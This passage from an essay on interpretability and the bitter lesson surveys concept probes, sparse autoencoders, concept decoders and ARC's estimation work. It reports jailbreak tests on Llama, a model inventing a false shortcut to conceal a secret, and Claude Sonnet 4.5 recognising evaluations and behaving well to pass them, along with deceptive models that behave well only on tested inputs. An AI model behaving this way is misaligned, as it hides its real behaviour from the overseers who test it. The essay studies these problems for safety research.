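So a general learning method trained on human games produced a program that plays like a person, which the human knowledge in Stockfish's rules had not done. Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Chessformer*, have since used one network design both to imitate human play and to win. Trained on human games, it predicts 57.1% of moves in a standard test, compared with 51.6% for the original Maia. No program could get close to 100% for amateurs, as *Learning to Imitate with Less* (2025) explains, because the same player doesn't always choose the same move in the same position. In Leela, which is built to win, the same design added more than 100 points to the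 program's Elo rating, the usual measure of playing strength, and configurations of Leela that used it beat Stockfish in major tournaments.

Larger networks predicted human moves better, with scores rising from 55.4% at 5 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) to 57.1% at 79 million. An earlier network with 355 million parameters scored 55.7% without search. The smallest of the new networks came close to that score at about one-seventieth of the size because its designers had fitted it to the geometry of the board. Scale can therefore help make networks more humanlike, as it helps with other goals, but human design matters too.

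Chess is an easier case than interpretability because the record of a game shows which move the person made, but there is usually no record of the right explanation. A program can also predict human moves without explaining them.

### Giving the method a concept

Two studies from 2025 come closer to testing explanation. Both compare sparse autoencoders, which find their own units, with methods that start from a given concept.

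In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora, Geiger, Potts and colleagues (2025) studied two layers in each of two open Google models, Gemma-2 2B and 9B. For each layer, they took 500 concepts from a public catalogue of sparse autoencoder entries with machine-written labels, and collected 144 texts per concept, half of which expressed it. They then tested whether each method could detect the concept in new texts, some of which used a related word in a different sense.

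One of the simplest methods is the difference in means. If activations average (3, 4) on texts that express a concept and (1, 4) on texts that don't, the concept's direction is the difference, (2, 0). A detection score is the chance that a text with the concept ranks above one without it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The researchers also tested steering, using each method to make the model write about the concept. A language model rated the results from 0 to 2 for fluency, relevance to the instruction and use of the concept, and the researchers combined the three ratings into one score.

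| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in means, from labelled texts | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Probe, from labelled texts | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Sparse autoencoder, entry chosen by its machine-written label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Sparse autoencoder, entry chosen with labelled texts | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Word counts, without the network | 0.914 | not tested |
| Asking a model in words | 0.929 | 0.894 |

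Methods that started from labelled texts clearly beat the sparse autoencoder at detection. But when the researchers used the same texts to choose a better entry from the autoencoder's dictionary, its score rose from 0.695 to 0.917, closing about 90% of the gap. The dictionary often had a suitable entry, but the machine-written label was on a different one. This looks a lot like the problem of the four words. Wu and colleagues attribute part of the poor result to the quality of the labels.

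The scores need some caution because simple word counts, which don't use the network at all, did almost as well as the best methods. The test therefore partly measured vocabulary. Supplying the concept also didn't guarantee success at steering, where the probe did worse than the sparse autoencoder. Asking the model in words worked best for steering, and its average score rose from about 0.71 on the smaller model to 1.07 on the larger one. A language model learns what English words mean from human text, and the larger model made better use of this, though two models are a small sample.

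In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) tested the importance of labels more directly. They describe a sparse autoencoder as a set of probes without known labels, and they took the missing labels from the tags that users put on their posts at Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites. They checked whether each dictionary entry was active mainly on posts with a particular tag, kept the 50 best matches for each website, and steered the 9B model with those entries. The results came close to AxBench's score for LoRA, a form of extra training that takes little compute, though prompting was still better. Some of the improvement comes from choosing the best matches and adjusting the strength of steering separately for each one, but the results still show that some entries work much better than one would expect from their machine-written labels.

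In the second comparison from 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to detect harmful intent in requests to Gemma-2 9B. They had 4,046 examples for training and 3,850 for a harder test with different sources and new jailbreaks (tricks for getting a model to answer harmful requests). They also included harmless requests that contained harmful text, such as a request to repeat the text in capitals.

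An ordinary probe on the full activations scored 0.999 on the harder test, on the same scale from 0.5 to 1. Probes using about 20 dictionary entries fit the training examples well but did distinctly worse on the harder test, and no single entry fit even the training examples well. The team had expected probes using only a few entries to cope better with the new examples, because they would have less opportunity to learn accidental patterns. Extra training of the sparse autoencoder on conversations closed only about half the gap between the two kinds of probe. The team decided to give research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

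The researchers offer several possible explanations. The sparse autoencoder may have failed to learn some relevant directions. Harmful intent may also not be a basic concept for the model, in which case the probe found a useful mixture of many other concepts. Harmful intent is also vague, and its meaning depends on the values of whoever writes the labels. Smith and colleagues doubt whether a model has one set of "true concepts" for a sparse autoencoder to find.

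Sparse autoencoders did help the team find a flaw in its data, which no list of concepts would have done. One of the best entries for separating harmful from harmless examples seemed to respond to question marks. The team then noticed that only the harmless examples contained questions, and corrected the data, which probably improved the ordinary probe too. But Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found that simpler methods could discover such accidental patterns about as well. In a related post, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they suggest that success at rebuilding activations may be a poor guide to success at the tasks people care about, as the third premise would lead us to expect.

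### Two readings of the results

A defender of the exception can point out that in every successful case, somebody had to supply the concept. The sparse autoencoders had plenty of data and computation, but they did not isolate harmful intent as a single entry. A probe found harmful intent once it was trained on examples that people had labeled harmful or harmless.

Supporters of the bitter lesson can reply that the probe is a general learned method. Nobody specified which parts of the network it should examine or how the network represents harmful intent, and the same procedure works for any concept with labelled examples. People don't have to write those examples either. In AxBench, a language model wrote the texts that expressed each concept, at less than $0.00006 per text. At that price, 144 texts for each of 16,000 concepts would cost less than $140. People need to supply only a phrase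 that names each concept, and in AxBench even the phrases came from a language model, though one that had learned English from human writing.

The second reading fits Sutton's history better. In speech recognition, the English words also came from people, who transcribed recordings for programs to learn from. Sutton still counts this as a victory for general methods, because they replaced hand-written knowledge of speech. If needing human words were enough to exempt a field, speech recognition would have been exempt too. R3 therefore doesn't follow from R1 and R2, which imply only that a learned explainer needs human data as well as the network.

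Nielsen quotes Danilo Rezende of DeepMind, who similarly thinks the lesson applies more where knowledge of a field is weak or hard to express mathematically. Unlike the symmetries of lattice field theory, harmful intent can't be written as a formula, and it was much easier for the DeepMind team to give examples of it.

The comparison with speech recognition is limited because a transcriber knows what the speaker said and can write down the right answer, whereas nobody knows how the model itself classifies requests. The labels for harmful intent describe only the requests. Human data can teach an explainer to use our words correctly without showing that the model relies on the concepts those words stand for.

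## Making human understanding part of the training objective

If human data can teach an explainer to use people's words, training might also teach it to produce explanations that people understand. On this view, the bitter lesson still applies to interpretability even though explanations must suit people, because a training objective can reward explanations for being understood. Jacob Steinhardt of Transluce argued for this in his late 2025 essay *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability*.

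Steinhardt's proposal has three steps. Researchers first choose a task that an assistant could do well only by learning something important about a network's internal structure, such as predicting the effects of interventions on the network or finding the neurons that turn a behaviour on or off. They then train the assistant on a large amount of data. Finally, they make its knowledge available to people, either by rewarding it for explaining itself or by building in a communication bottleneck, a narrow, readable channel that all its information must pass through.

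Steinhardt offers this as an alternative to two programmes. "Pragmatic" interpretability focuses on measurable safety tasks, and he thinks it underemphasises how networks combine simple parts. "Ambitious" interpretability seeks a complete account of a network from the bottom up, which he considers indirect and perhaps impossible. In his proposal, the assistant would need something like that complete account to answer people's questions. He also considers his approach the "most aligned with the bitter lesson", since researchers can improve the assistant by adding data and computation.

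Steinhardt thinks sparse features are good because people can inspect them. A common argument for sparse autoencoders is instead that they separate concepts that a network has packed into overlapping directions. If Steinhardt is right, a list of active features is only one readable format among several. He suggests that the channel could carry logical formulas instead. A formula could record who bit whom, while the list "dog, man, bites" fits both "dog bites man" and "man bites dog".

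He also proposes rewarding the assistant for how well people perform with its help. Suppose people correctly predict a model's behaviour in 60 of 100 cases on their own, and in 85 after reading the assistant's explanations. The assistant could be rewarded for the improvement of 25 cases. Rewarding explanations merely because people approve of them could teach it to write explanations that are pleasing but false. Steinhardt suggests that a language model could stand in for the human during training.

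### LatentQA

In 2024, Steinhardt, Alexander Pan and Lijie Chen developed LatentQA, an earlier method that trains a model to answer questions about activations. As Barez and colleagues describe it, a commercial language model writes a control prompt, such as an instruction to be rude, along with a question about it and the correct answer. The model under study processes the control prompt, and researchers store its activations. A second model, the decoder, receives these activations and the question and learns to give the correct answer.

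The decoder reads the full activations, so its user can't easily tell which parts led to an answer. It is also uncertain how well the decoder handles questions unlike those in its training data. According to *Activation Oracles* (2025), later work trained such decoders only for narrow purposes, such as describing sparse autoencoder features or a model's beliefs about its user, and tested them on similar tasks.

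### How a Predictive Concept Decoder works

Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Concept Decoders*, put a bottleneck in front of the decoder. The team includes Steinhardt. Its encoder computes

x′ = M · TopK(Ex + a).

As in a sparse autoencoder, Ex + a gives one number for each concept in a dictionary. TopK keeps the k largest numbers and sets the others to zero. The matrix M turns the result into a list x′ that the decoder takes as input in place of a piece of text. For the earlier activation (3, 4), with the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8) and no offsets, Ex is (3, 4, 5). If k = 1, TopK gives (0, 0, 5), so the decoder receives only the third concept, with a strength of 5.

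The encoder doesn't receive the question, so it has to choose concepts that are useful for many questions. The decoder, which has no access to the original activations, starts as a copy of the model under study, and training adjusts only a small set of additional weights.

In the first stage of training, the encoder and decoder learn together from FineWeb, a large collection of web text. Each example has 48 tokens (words or pieces of words), divided into three parts of 16. The model under study reads the first two parts. The encoder turns its activations on the middle part into concepts, and the decoder uses these to predict the last part. If z is what the encoder passes on and s₁ to s₁₆ are the tokens of the last part, the loss is

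L = −[ln p(s₁ | z) + ln p(s₂ | s₁, z) + … + ln p(s₁₆ | s₁, …, s₁₅, z)],

where p is the probability that the decoder gives to the correct token. A token with probability 0.5 adds 0.69 to the loss, and one with probability 0.9 adds only 0.11. Nobody has to label the examples, because the text contains the answers.

But those answers come from the person who wrote the web page, and the model under study might have continued the passage differently. The loss therefore rewards concepts that are informative about the text, whether or not the model uses them. The team also tried training the decoder to match the model's own predictions, which worked slightly less well.

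In the second stage, the encoder stays fixed while the decoder learns to answer questions about what the model assumes about its user, such as whether the user is married. The data cover 80 attributes, and the team held out two of them, gender and age, for testing. Half of the training examples still come from FineWeb so the decoder doesn't forget what it learned in the first stage.

### Results on Llama-3.1-8B

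Huang and colleagues tested the method on Llama-3.1-8B, with a dictionary of 32,768 concepts, 16 of which were active for each token. They trained it on 18, 36, 72 and 144 million tokens. In the 72-million-token run, nearly a third of the concepts at first fell out of use. After the team added a second loss that moves unused concepts closer to current activations, over 90% stayed in use.

To measure readability, the team scored machine-written descriptions of the concepts with the prediction test that Transluce had used for neurons. The average score for 400 concepts rose with more data but began to level off around 100 million tokens. Below 36 million tokens, the new method's concepts scored better than those of sparse autoencoders trained on the same text with either 16 or 50 active entries. With more data, the sparse autoencoders with 50 active entries scored better than the new method.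 Allowing the new method more active concepts didn't help.

The team then trained sparse autoencoders to preserve the model's predictions instead of its activations, and their scores levelled off too. The team suspects that prediction may be too easy a goal, which would leave the encoder little to learn from. The plateau is a problem for a method whose main attraction is that it scales. At the largest budget, the most readable concepts came from a method that only rebuilds activations, although its users would have to read 50 entries per token instead of 16.

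The comparison with LatentQA was more encouraging. Both decoders had the same training text and questions. On questions about users' gender and age, the new method did worse at first but about equally well from 36 million tokens onwards, even though LatentQA reads the full activations. The decoder performed poorly with an encoder taken from an already trained sparse autoencoder, so learning the concepts together with the decoder mattered, as Steinhardt's proposal would predict.

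In another test, the team used three kinds of jailbreak to make Llama give dangerous instructions, then asked what the model was thinking about. When the jailbreak presented the instructions as part of a dream, the new method named the harmful action half the time, while LatentQA and Llama itself did so less than 30% of the time. When the jailbreak had three characters tell a story one word at a time, removing the 16-concept bottleneck more than tripled the new method's success, because the activations contained the information but too little of it got through the bottleneck.

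The team also gave Llama the answer to a question about prime numbers as a "top-secret shortcut". When asked afterwards about shortcuts, Llama tended to answer with a clever but invented mathematical trick. The new decoder without a bottleneck was best at revealing the shortcut, and LatentQA did almost as well. With a bottleneck of 16 concepts, the decoder had some success only after training on 72 million tokens. The bottleneck lowers accuracy on difficult tasks, but on several of them the gap narrowed as training continued.

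In return, people can compare the decoder's answers with the active concepts. Llama usually cited the user's safety when it refused harmful requests, but the decoder mentioned legal liability about half of the time. For 48 of 50 requests, the description of one of the most active concepts included legal contexts, but it also included full stops and references to future events, so this is weak support for the decoder's answer. The support is better for an error with decimals, where Llama often says that 9.11 is greater than 9.9. The decoder mentioned times and dates about 30% of the time, and concepts related to dates were among the most active in over 90% of cases. Earlier researchers had corrected the same error by suppressing neurons related to dates.

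### How much 16 concepts can carry

The number of ways to choose 16 concepts from 32,768 is

(32,768 × 32,767 × … × 32,753) / 16!.

Since 32,768 is 2¹⁵, the product of the 16 numbers is almost exactly 2²⁴⁰, and 16! is about 2⁴⁴·³. The identities of the active concepts can therefore carry up to 240 − 44.3 ≈ 196 bits per token. The original activation has 4,096 numbers, or 65,536 bits if each number takes 16 bits, so 196 bits is about 0.3% of its size.

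Although the channel is narrow compared with the activation, it can carry much more than the identity of a single text token. Llama's vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens, so identifying one takes only 17 bits. The encoder could in principle pass on the token itself and use the other 179 bits for something else.

The identities of the concepts carry fewer bits than this figure, because some concepts are more common than others and many tend to occur together. But TopK also passes on the strengths of the 16 concepts, which could add another 256 bits at 16 bits each.

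The figure also doesn't show that people can read the list. A readable code would have one concept for each of the four kinds of text in the earlier example. A more compact code would have only two concepts, one active for recipes and contracts and the other for football reports and contracts. If both are active, the text is a contract. If only the first is active, it is a recipe, if only the second is, it is a football report, and if neither is, it is French. A decoder could learn either code, but someone who looked up the texts for one concept in the compact code would find a puzzling mixture. A narrow channel doesn't rule out the compact code, so if the list is readable, that must be due to something else or to luck.

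### Models trained with labelled concepts

Another way to train for understanding is to give the model labelled concepts while it learns language. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) did this in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* at Guide Labs, a company that builds such models and has an interest in showing that they scale. Its chief executive, Julius Adebayo, supervised the work. His *Interpretable Intelligence* (2024) presents such models as the company's alternative to reverse engineering.

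The team's concept labels come mostly from a language model. Mistral-Small, an open model, wrote about 500 million tags for 44 million passages. A program grouped the 14 million distinct tags into 80,000 clusters by meaning and discarded the incoherent ones. Mistral-Small then named the remaining clusters, and the team merged near-duplicates, leaving about 33,600 concepts. Short lists for tone, demographic references and alignment brought the total to 33,732. A smaller model then applied these labels to the training text.

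Nine people looked at the words most typical of each of 100 concepts, and in 55% of their responses they judged that the words formed a recognisable concept. Eight people rated possible names for 34 concepts without knowing who had written each name. The machine-written names averaged 3.98 out of 5, compared with 3.50 for names written by other people and less than 3 for the names of similar but different concepts. This is good evidence that a language model can give concepts names that people accept, though the 34 concepts are only 0.1% of the library.

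Just before the output, the model writes its activation h as a sum:

h = k + u + r.

Here k combines the directions of labelled concepts, u combines the directions of further concepts that the model learns without labels, and r is the remainder. The score for each possible next word is exactly the sum of the contributions from k, u and r. Additional losses train the model to detect the labelled concepts, to leave little in r, and to keep k and u from carrying the same information.

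The team trained models over three orders of magnitude of computation and measured four properties. Concept loss is the error in detecting labelled concepts, and independence loss measures the overlap between k and u. Concept contribution is the share of the output that comes from k and u, and alignment is a language model's rating of how well the words a concept promotes match its label. The team fitted each measure with

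m(C) = e ± A · C^(−β),

where C is the amount of computation and e is the value that the measure approaches as C grows. All four improved with computation, both in ordinary language models and in diffusion models, which learn by filling in masked words. These fits explained 49% to 75% of the variation between models, and fits that treated model size and data separately explained 62% to 94%. Guide Labs' *Interpretability Has Scaling Laws* (2026) reports that larger models detect and separate concepts better, while more data improves the match with the labels.

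The team also used the small models to forecast results for Steerling-8B, a diffusion model with 8 billion parameters trained on 1.35 trillion tokens.

| Measure | Better if | Forecast from computation | Forecast from size and data | Steerling-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept loss | lower | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Independence loss | lower | 2.157 | 0.624 | 1.550 |
| Concept contribution | higher | 0.915 | 0.844 | 0.876 |
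| Alignment (1 to 5) | higher | 3.870 | 3.967 | 3.770 |

Guide Labs says that Steerling-8B's independence loss was better than predicted. It was better than the forecast based on computation, but much worse than the forecast from the fit that explained more of the variation. The loss had also risen sharply near the end of the main training run, and the value in the table was measured after a further stage of training that was partly meant to fix this.

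The concept loss is hard to interpret because almost all of the 33,732 labels are absent from any given passage. If a passage has eight labels, a detector that ignored the text and gave every label the same probability could get a loss as low as about 0.0022.

Concept contribution has a more serious weakness, because it also counts concepts the model found for itself. If k adds 6 to a word's score, u adds 2 and r adds 1, the contribution is 8/9, or 0.89. If k adds 1 and u adds 7 instead, it is still 0.89, although only a ninth of the score comes from labelled concepts. Steerling-8B's score of 0.876 therefore doesn't show that most of its output depends on the library.

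Madsen and colleagues show that the labelled concepts can change what the model writes. In a test near the end of the main training run, steering with a concept's direction scored 1.07 out of 2 for expressing the concept, compared with 0.91 for asking in the prompt. But text quality fell from 1.59 to 0.97, and about a third of the concepts never became active at any strength. The team did not train the model on steering until the next stage.

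The labels seem to reduce the model's general ability only slightly. The team reports that Steerling-8B comes within about 10% of the average benchmark score of open models of similar size, which used 2 to 16 times as much computation.

### What people still choose

A defender of the exemption could say that these methods keep human concepts and only move them. This is true of Steerling-8B, whose library is an ontology that the team fixed before training. Researchers didn't write the 33,732 labels themselves, which makes the library easier to extend than Deep Blue's 8,000 features. But a concept the library lacks can only appear in u or r. The model has about three times as many unlabelled concepts as labelled ones, and the team still kept r because removing it weakened the model too much. Sutton would expect a fixed list like this to become a growing handicap. The team hopes future libraries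 will adapt and grow.

Predictive Concept Decoders leave more to training. Researchers choose how many concepts may be active, but not which ones. This is closer to convolution, which determines how a vision network processes an image without specifying which features to detect. A limit of 16 active concepts is a human preference about the form of an explanation, and calling it an ontology would be misleading.

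The questions are a harder case. In the first stage, the question is always what text comes next, which requires no list of categories. The second stage uses 80 attributes, such as employment and marital status, which are human categories that someone had to choose. The decoder learned to answer questions about gender and age without training on them, but these are much like the other 78 attributes. Its answers about jailbreaks and secret shortcuts are better evidence that it can generalize beyond the list.

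The choice of a stand-in for the human matters most. Huang and colleagues call the decoder a "(very rough) proxy for the human", and note that if the decoder were a person, the concepts would be readable by design. But their decoder starts as a copy of Llama, the model it has to explain. It may be able to use concepts that Llama has but people don't, and the loss doesn't penalize the encoder for relying on them. In one example, the system prompt implied that the user was male, and the relevant concepts had descriptions about the names "Jeff" and "Luis". A person might guess what these concepts meant, but the decoder had been trained to use them.

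People could not replace the decoder for the whole of training. The 72-million-token run used about 4.5 million passages, which would take 75,000 hours at one minute each, or more than 35 years of full-time work. But people could work through a few thousand passages, using only the lists of concepts and their descriptions. If their answers improved as the decoder's did, the decoder would be a reasonable stand-in for people, and more computation would be producing explanations that people can use. If only the decoder improved, more computation would just be helping two copies of Llama communicate with each other. Huang and colleagues' results can't distinguish these cases, because their readability scores also come from language models.

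## Explanations that no person has to read

A learned explainer needs human data because people have to understand its explanations, but some researchers would drop that requirement. The premise that an explanation must be in human concepts (R1) would then no longer hold, and the argument for exempting interpretability from the bitter lesson would fail. Explaining a network would be like playing chess, where a program can win without people understanding its moves.

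The main reason for dropping the requirement that people understand explanations comes from Sutton's second point, that the contents of minds are irredeemably complex. If this is true of a trained network, any explanation short enough for a person to understand must leave out most of what the network does.

### The argument from complexity

Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott make a version of this argument in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025). A leading model's weights fill terabytes, while a person can work with perhaps a paragraph, which is less than a kilobyte and so at least a billion times smaller. They reason that if such a short description could capture the model's behaviour, developers could probably have built a far smaller model. They quote the deep learning pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who said in 2018 that if simple rules were enough to tell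 whether an image contains a pedestrian, the problem would have been solved ages ago.

Hendrycks and Hiscott compare neural networks to other complex systems, in which huge numbers of parts interact weakly. Meteorologists don't forecast the weather by tracking every molecule. Drivers often can't say why they chose one parking space over another, because too many small influences contributed to the choice.

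A short explanation may also leave out what matters most for safety. Much of a model's complexity serves unusual cases that no simple rule covers, and these are often the dangerous ones. Suppose an explanation correctly predicts what a model does on 999,000 of a million requests, and the model does something dangerous on ten. All ten could be among the 1,000 that the explanation gets wrong.

Hendrycks and Hiscott add that the field has a poor record. Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered most to a network, barely changed when researchers set some of the network's layers to random values. A neuron in BERT, an early language model, seemed to respond to one kind of sentence until researchers tested it on different texts. DeepMind researchers spent months studying how Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, did one task, and the parts of the model they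 identified did worse when the format of the task changed slightly.

Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer representation engineering, in which researchers look for patterns across many neurons that correspond to a characteristic such as honesty, then strengthen or weaken them. They want to drop the demand for a detailed mechanism but still use human concepts. Their argument supports dropping readability only with the added premise that higher-level descriptions also leave out too much.

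The best reply is that an explanation doesn't have to cover the whole model. Someone who asks why a model refused a request needs only the causes of that refusal. A meteorologist can truthfully explain tomorrow's rain by an approaching cold front, without describing the molecules. A short description also doesn't imply that a smaller model would have done. Michael Winer of the Alignment Research Center, in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, gives the example of AlphaZero. In principle, the rules of the games, the learning algorithm and a random seed specify the whole network. But to get a move out of this short description, a computer would have to repeat the training, so the network is still worth having. (The description would also be little help to someone who wanted to know why AlphaZero had made a particular move.)

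This reply works for questions about behaviour people have already seen. It is weaker for asking whether a model would ever do something catastrophic, because the answer depends on every possible input, including those nobody has thought to try.

### Estimates without samples

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit, accepts that networks are too complex for people to understand fully, but does not accept that they are too complex to explain. Its 2025 research statement, *Competing with sampling*, describes explanations that are written in a formal language and may be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible to people. An algorithm would use the explanation to estimate how the network behaves.

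Suppose a detector C outputs 1 if a model's output is catastrophic and 0 otherwise. If M(x) is the model's output for the input x, and D describes how likely each input is, the probability of a catastrophe is the average

E[C(M(x))], with x drawn from D.

The usual way to estimate the probability that a model causes a catastrophe is sampling, which means running it on many random inputs and counting the catastrophes. If the probability is one in a billion, a million runs have a 99.9% chance of producing none. ARC wants an algorithm that estimates the probability from the model's structure instead. Developers could then train the model to lower this estimate, even if they had never seen it cause a catastrophe.

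ARC's own example is a detector that outputs 1 only if three conditions all hold. If each has a probability of one in a million and the three are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is

10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸.

If an event requires three independent conditions, each with a one-in-a-million chance, sampling would need about 10¹⁸ runs to find it. Estimating the three probabilities separately takes roughly three million runs, but multiplying them is only correct if the conditions are independent. If the same hidden cause produced all three, they would always occur together, and the probability would be one in a million, a trillion times higher. The explanation has to record such connections. The estimate is called heuristic because it assumes independence wherever the explanation gives no reason to expect a connection.

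ARC calls such methods mechanistic, although it has no formal definition of the term. The main idea is never to assume that a network treats unexamined inputs like examined ones. Suppose a network has 2³⁰ possible inputs, about a billion, and a simple analysis of its structure suggests an average output of 0. An algorithm then runs 100 inputs and gets 1 every time. Sampling would put the average at 1, but a mechanistic method would put it at 100/2³⁰, or about 0.0000001, because it keeps the estimate of 0 for every input it hasn't checked. The reason for this seemingly perverse caution is that a deceptive model might behave well on exactly the inputs that people are likely to test. If the network does always output 1, ARC believes that there is a reason, and that a good explanation would include it.

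### From one layer to the next

A small network shows how such an estimate works. Let x₁ and x₂ be independent inputs from the standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. The first layer computes a = max(0, x₁) and b = max(0, x₂), and the output is y = max(0, a − b). The problem is to find the average of y without running the network.

Both a and b have a mean of 1/√(2π) ≈ 0.399 and a variance of 1/2 − 1/(2π) ≈ 0.341. So a − b has a mean of 0 and a variance of 0.682. Now comes the heuristic step, which is to treat a − b as normally distributed. The average of y would then be

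√0.682 / √(2π) ≈ 0.329.

The true average is 1/(2√π) ≈ 0.282, so the estimate is about 17% too high. One reason is that a − b is exactly 0 a quarter of the time, when both inputs are negative, whereas a normally distributed value is never exactly 0.

Tracking more statistics can reduce the error. ARC's method uses cumulants, a series of statistics that starts with means, variances and covariances and continues with measures of how far a distribution departs from the normal one. It calculates each layer's cumulants from those of the previous layer. Wide layers help because each unit sums hundreds of terms, and the sum is usually closer to normal.

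In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) tested this on simple networks with random weights and normally distributed inputs. They proved that for a fixed number of layers and a small enough target error, their best method needs less computation than sampling by a factor that grows in proportion to the network's width. The proof covers a restricted class of networks, which they expect they can extend. In experiments with 256 units per layer, the best versions did about 1,000 times better than sampling with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 times better with four. With eight hidden layers, the version that tracked the most cumulants did worse than sampling.

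The results for rare events are the most relevant to safety. The team changed the networks to output 1 only when a value exceeded 3, so the average output was the small probability of exceeding 3. With enough computation for 5,695 runs, sampling does worse than guessing zero when the probability is below about 1 in 5,700. At probabilities 100 times lower, the new method's typical error was still under 30%.

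These networks were untrained, however, and nobody needs to know what a random network will do. When Wu, Lecomte and colleagues used their estimates to train a tiny network to imitate another, the method was slightly less efficient than ordinary training. They suggest this may be because their guarantees cover only random weights. Real inputs, such as requests to a chatbot, also don't follow a known formula.

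The Alignment Research Center (ARC) is now running a public contest to improve the method. AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* says that the current round uses random networks with 16 layers of 1,024 units and closes to entries on 17 October 2026. Contestants may use sampling if they think it will win, and ARC's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* encourages them to use language models as much as they like. The organisers think that some of their core problems may now be solvable through repeated small improvements on a well-defined score. Search and learning have usually done well on problems of that kind.

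### Explaining a trained network

For trained networks, ARC wants a second program to run alongside the training and build up an explanation as the network develops. The finished weights alone may not be enough, because most cryptographers believe that a program can be scrambled so that its code reveals nothing beyond its inputs and outputs. ARC aims for the second program to use about as much computation as the training itself. This would roughly double the cost of a model, which ARC considers a small price for avoiding catastrophe.

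So far this is mostly a plan. By late 2025 the researchers had made partial progress on two-layer networks in which only one layer was trained. Winer writes that they don't fully understand a single non-trivial example of finding structure and passing it to an estimator.

*Returning to ARC*, a 2026 post by the organisation's executive director, describes the programme as two bets. The first, which the director considers very likely to be right, is that everything a computation does has a good explanation. Mathematicians and physicists generally find this in their own fields, and on this view a network with trillions of parameters differs from the systems they study only in complexity. The second bet is that finding an explanation for a behaviour is not much harder than finding the behaviour itself, so if training can produce the behaviour, a similar search can produce the explanation. The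 director gives this less than an even chance, and puts the probability of achieving ARC's most ambitious goals in time at about 10%.

In *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, a former ARC researcher argues that an explanation of limited size has to leave something out. If the search for one rewards accounting for the model's good performance, the explanation might omit a tendency to scheme, because that tendency contributes nothing to the performance. ARC claimed in a later reply to have much clearer answers to most such questions in 2026 than a year earlier, but admitted that they may not be more comforting.

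ARC also hoped to use explanations to flag individual outputs. If an explanation shows why a model does well in training, a program could check whether the same reasons apply to a new output. For example, a model might give true answers because it is reporting what it knows, or because it believes it is being trained. The program would flag an answer that was convincing for an unusual reason. This idea, called mechanistic anomaly detection, is related to ARC's earlier problem of eliciting latent knowledge, or getting a model to report what it knows. Winer says that nobody has turned the idea into a precise mathematical conjecture, and that it is mostly on hold.

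The goal of ARC's programme fits the bitter lesson better than its current work does. An accurate estimate is a clear objective, extra computation improves it, and no one has to read anything. But the existing estimators come from human mathematics, and they have to beat sampling, a general method that uses computation with almost no insight. In this respect the work is closer to factoring whole numbers, one of Nielsen's exceptions to the lesson. The programme will test the bitter lesson only when a machine finds the explanations.

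### Judging methods by what they achieve

Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind would also stop requiring a full explanation, for more practical reasons. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), the team reports that it has moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. It now judges methods by their results on proxy tasks, which can be measured on current models and track progress towards a larger goal. The team recommends that researchers try the simplest methods first, including just asking the model, and develop something more complicated only if those fail.

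The team's main example comes from Anthropic. When researchers there tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release, its rate of misaligned behaviour had unexpectedly dropped to 0%. The model had become better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action to pass them. When the researchers subtracted a direction associated with being tested from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8%. They had found this direction using a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better.

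This counts against the claim by Hendrycks and Hiscott that the returns from interpretability have been "roughly nonexistent". But the method that worked was close to the representation engineering they recommend, and it required very little understanding of how the model recognised a test. So the result also supports their view that safety work doesn't need a detailed understanding of mechanisms.

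Proxy tasks give researchers something to optimise, which the bitter lesson requires, but a method can do well on a proxy without achieving the real goal. Nanda's team gives the example of a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions such as "I should lie now", which could get a perfect score on a benchmark and still miss a model that deceives people strategically. The team wants researchers to keep asking how a proxy might differ from the real goal, so it still relies on human judgement to choose the tasks. Some of the tasks also test human understanding directly. In one experiment, researchers trained a model to have a hidden goal, and others who didn't know the goal had to find it.

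Aryaman Arora, one of the researchers behind AxBench, had gone further in a December 2024 post, writing that useful explanations of language models might not require any more progress in understanding them. Researchers could use much more computation to search for explanations automatically, and score each by how well a second model can use it to reconstruct the network's activations. In his view, it doesn't matter whether an explanation is "the truth", as long as it accounts for the model's behaviour. He cited the bitter lesson as the reason and Transluce's neuron descriptions as an example.

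Arora's proposal, unlike ARC's, keeps explanations readable by putting them in ordinary language. He drops the demand that researchers first work out the right theory of circuits or concepts. His standard is reasonable if the explanation also predicts behaviour on new inputs. It is less safe if explanations are scored only on ordinary inputs, because an explanation can fit those well and fail on the rare cases that worry Hendrycks and Hiscott.

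### What people still need to understand

Even if machines produce and use the explanations, somebody has to define what the machines should look for. ARC's detector needs a definition of catastrophe, and its wider plan needs a mathematical function that scores outputs as better or worse. Winer calls this the most neglected part of the programme. One difficulty is distinguishing an AI that improves the world from one that merely persuades its user that the world has improved.

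People can define many harms without knowing anything about the model's internals. A working recipe for a nerve agent is dangerous however the model came to write it. They can't define deception this way, because a model that says an unsafe bridge is safe may be mistaken or lying, and its words are the same in either case. The difference lies in what the model represents as true, so a definition of deception has to connect a human concept to something inside the model, though this requires much less than a full explanation. The experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a similar problem, since subtracting a direction might change a model's behaviour through side effects. Nanda's team considers it a core difficulty to verify that a behaviour depends on the model's awareness of being tested.

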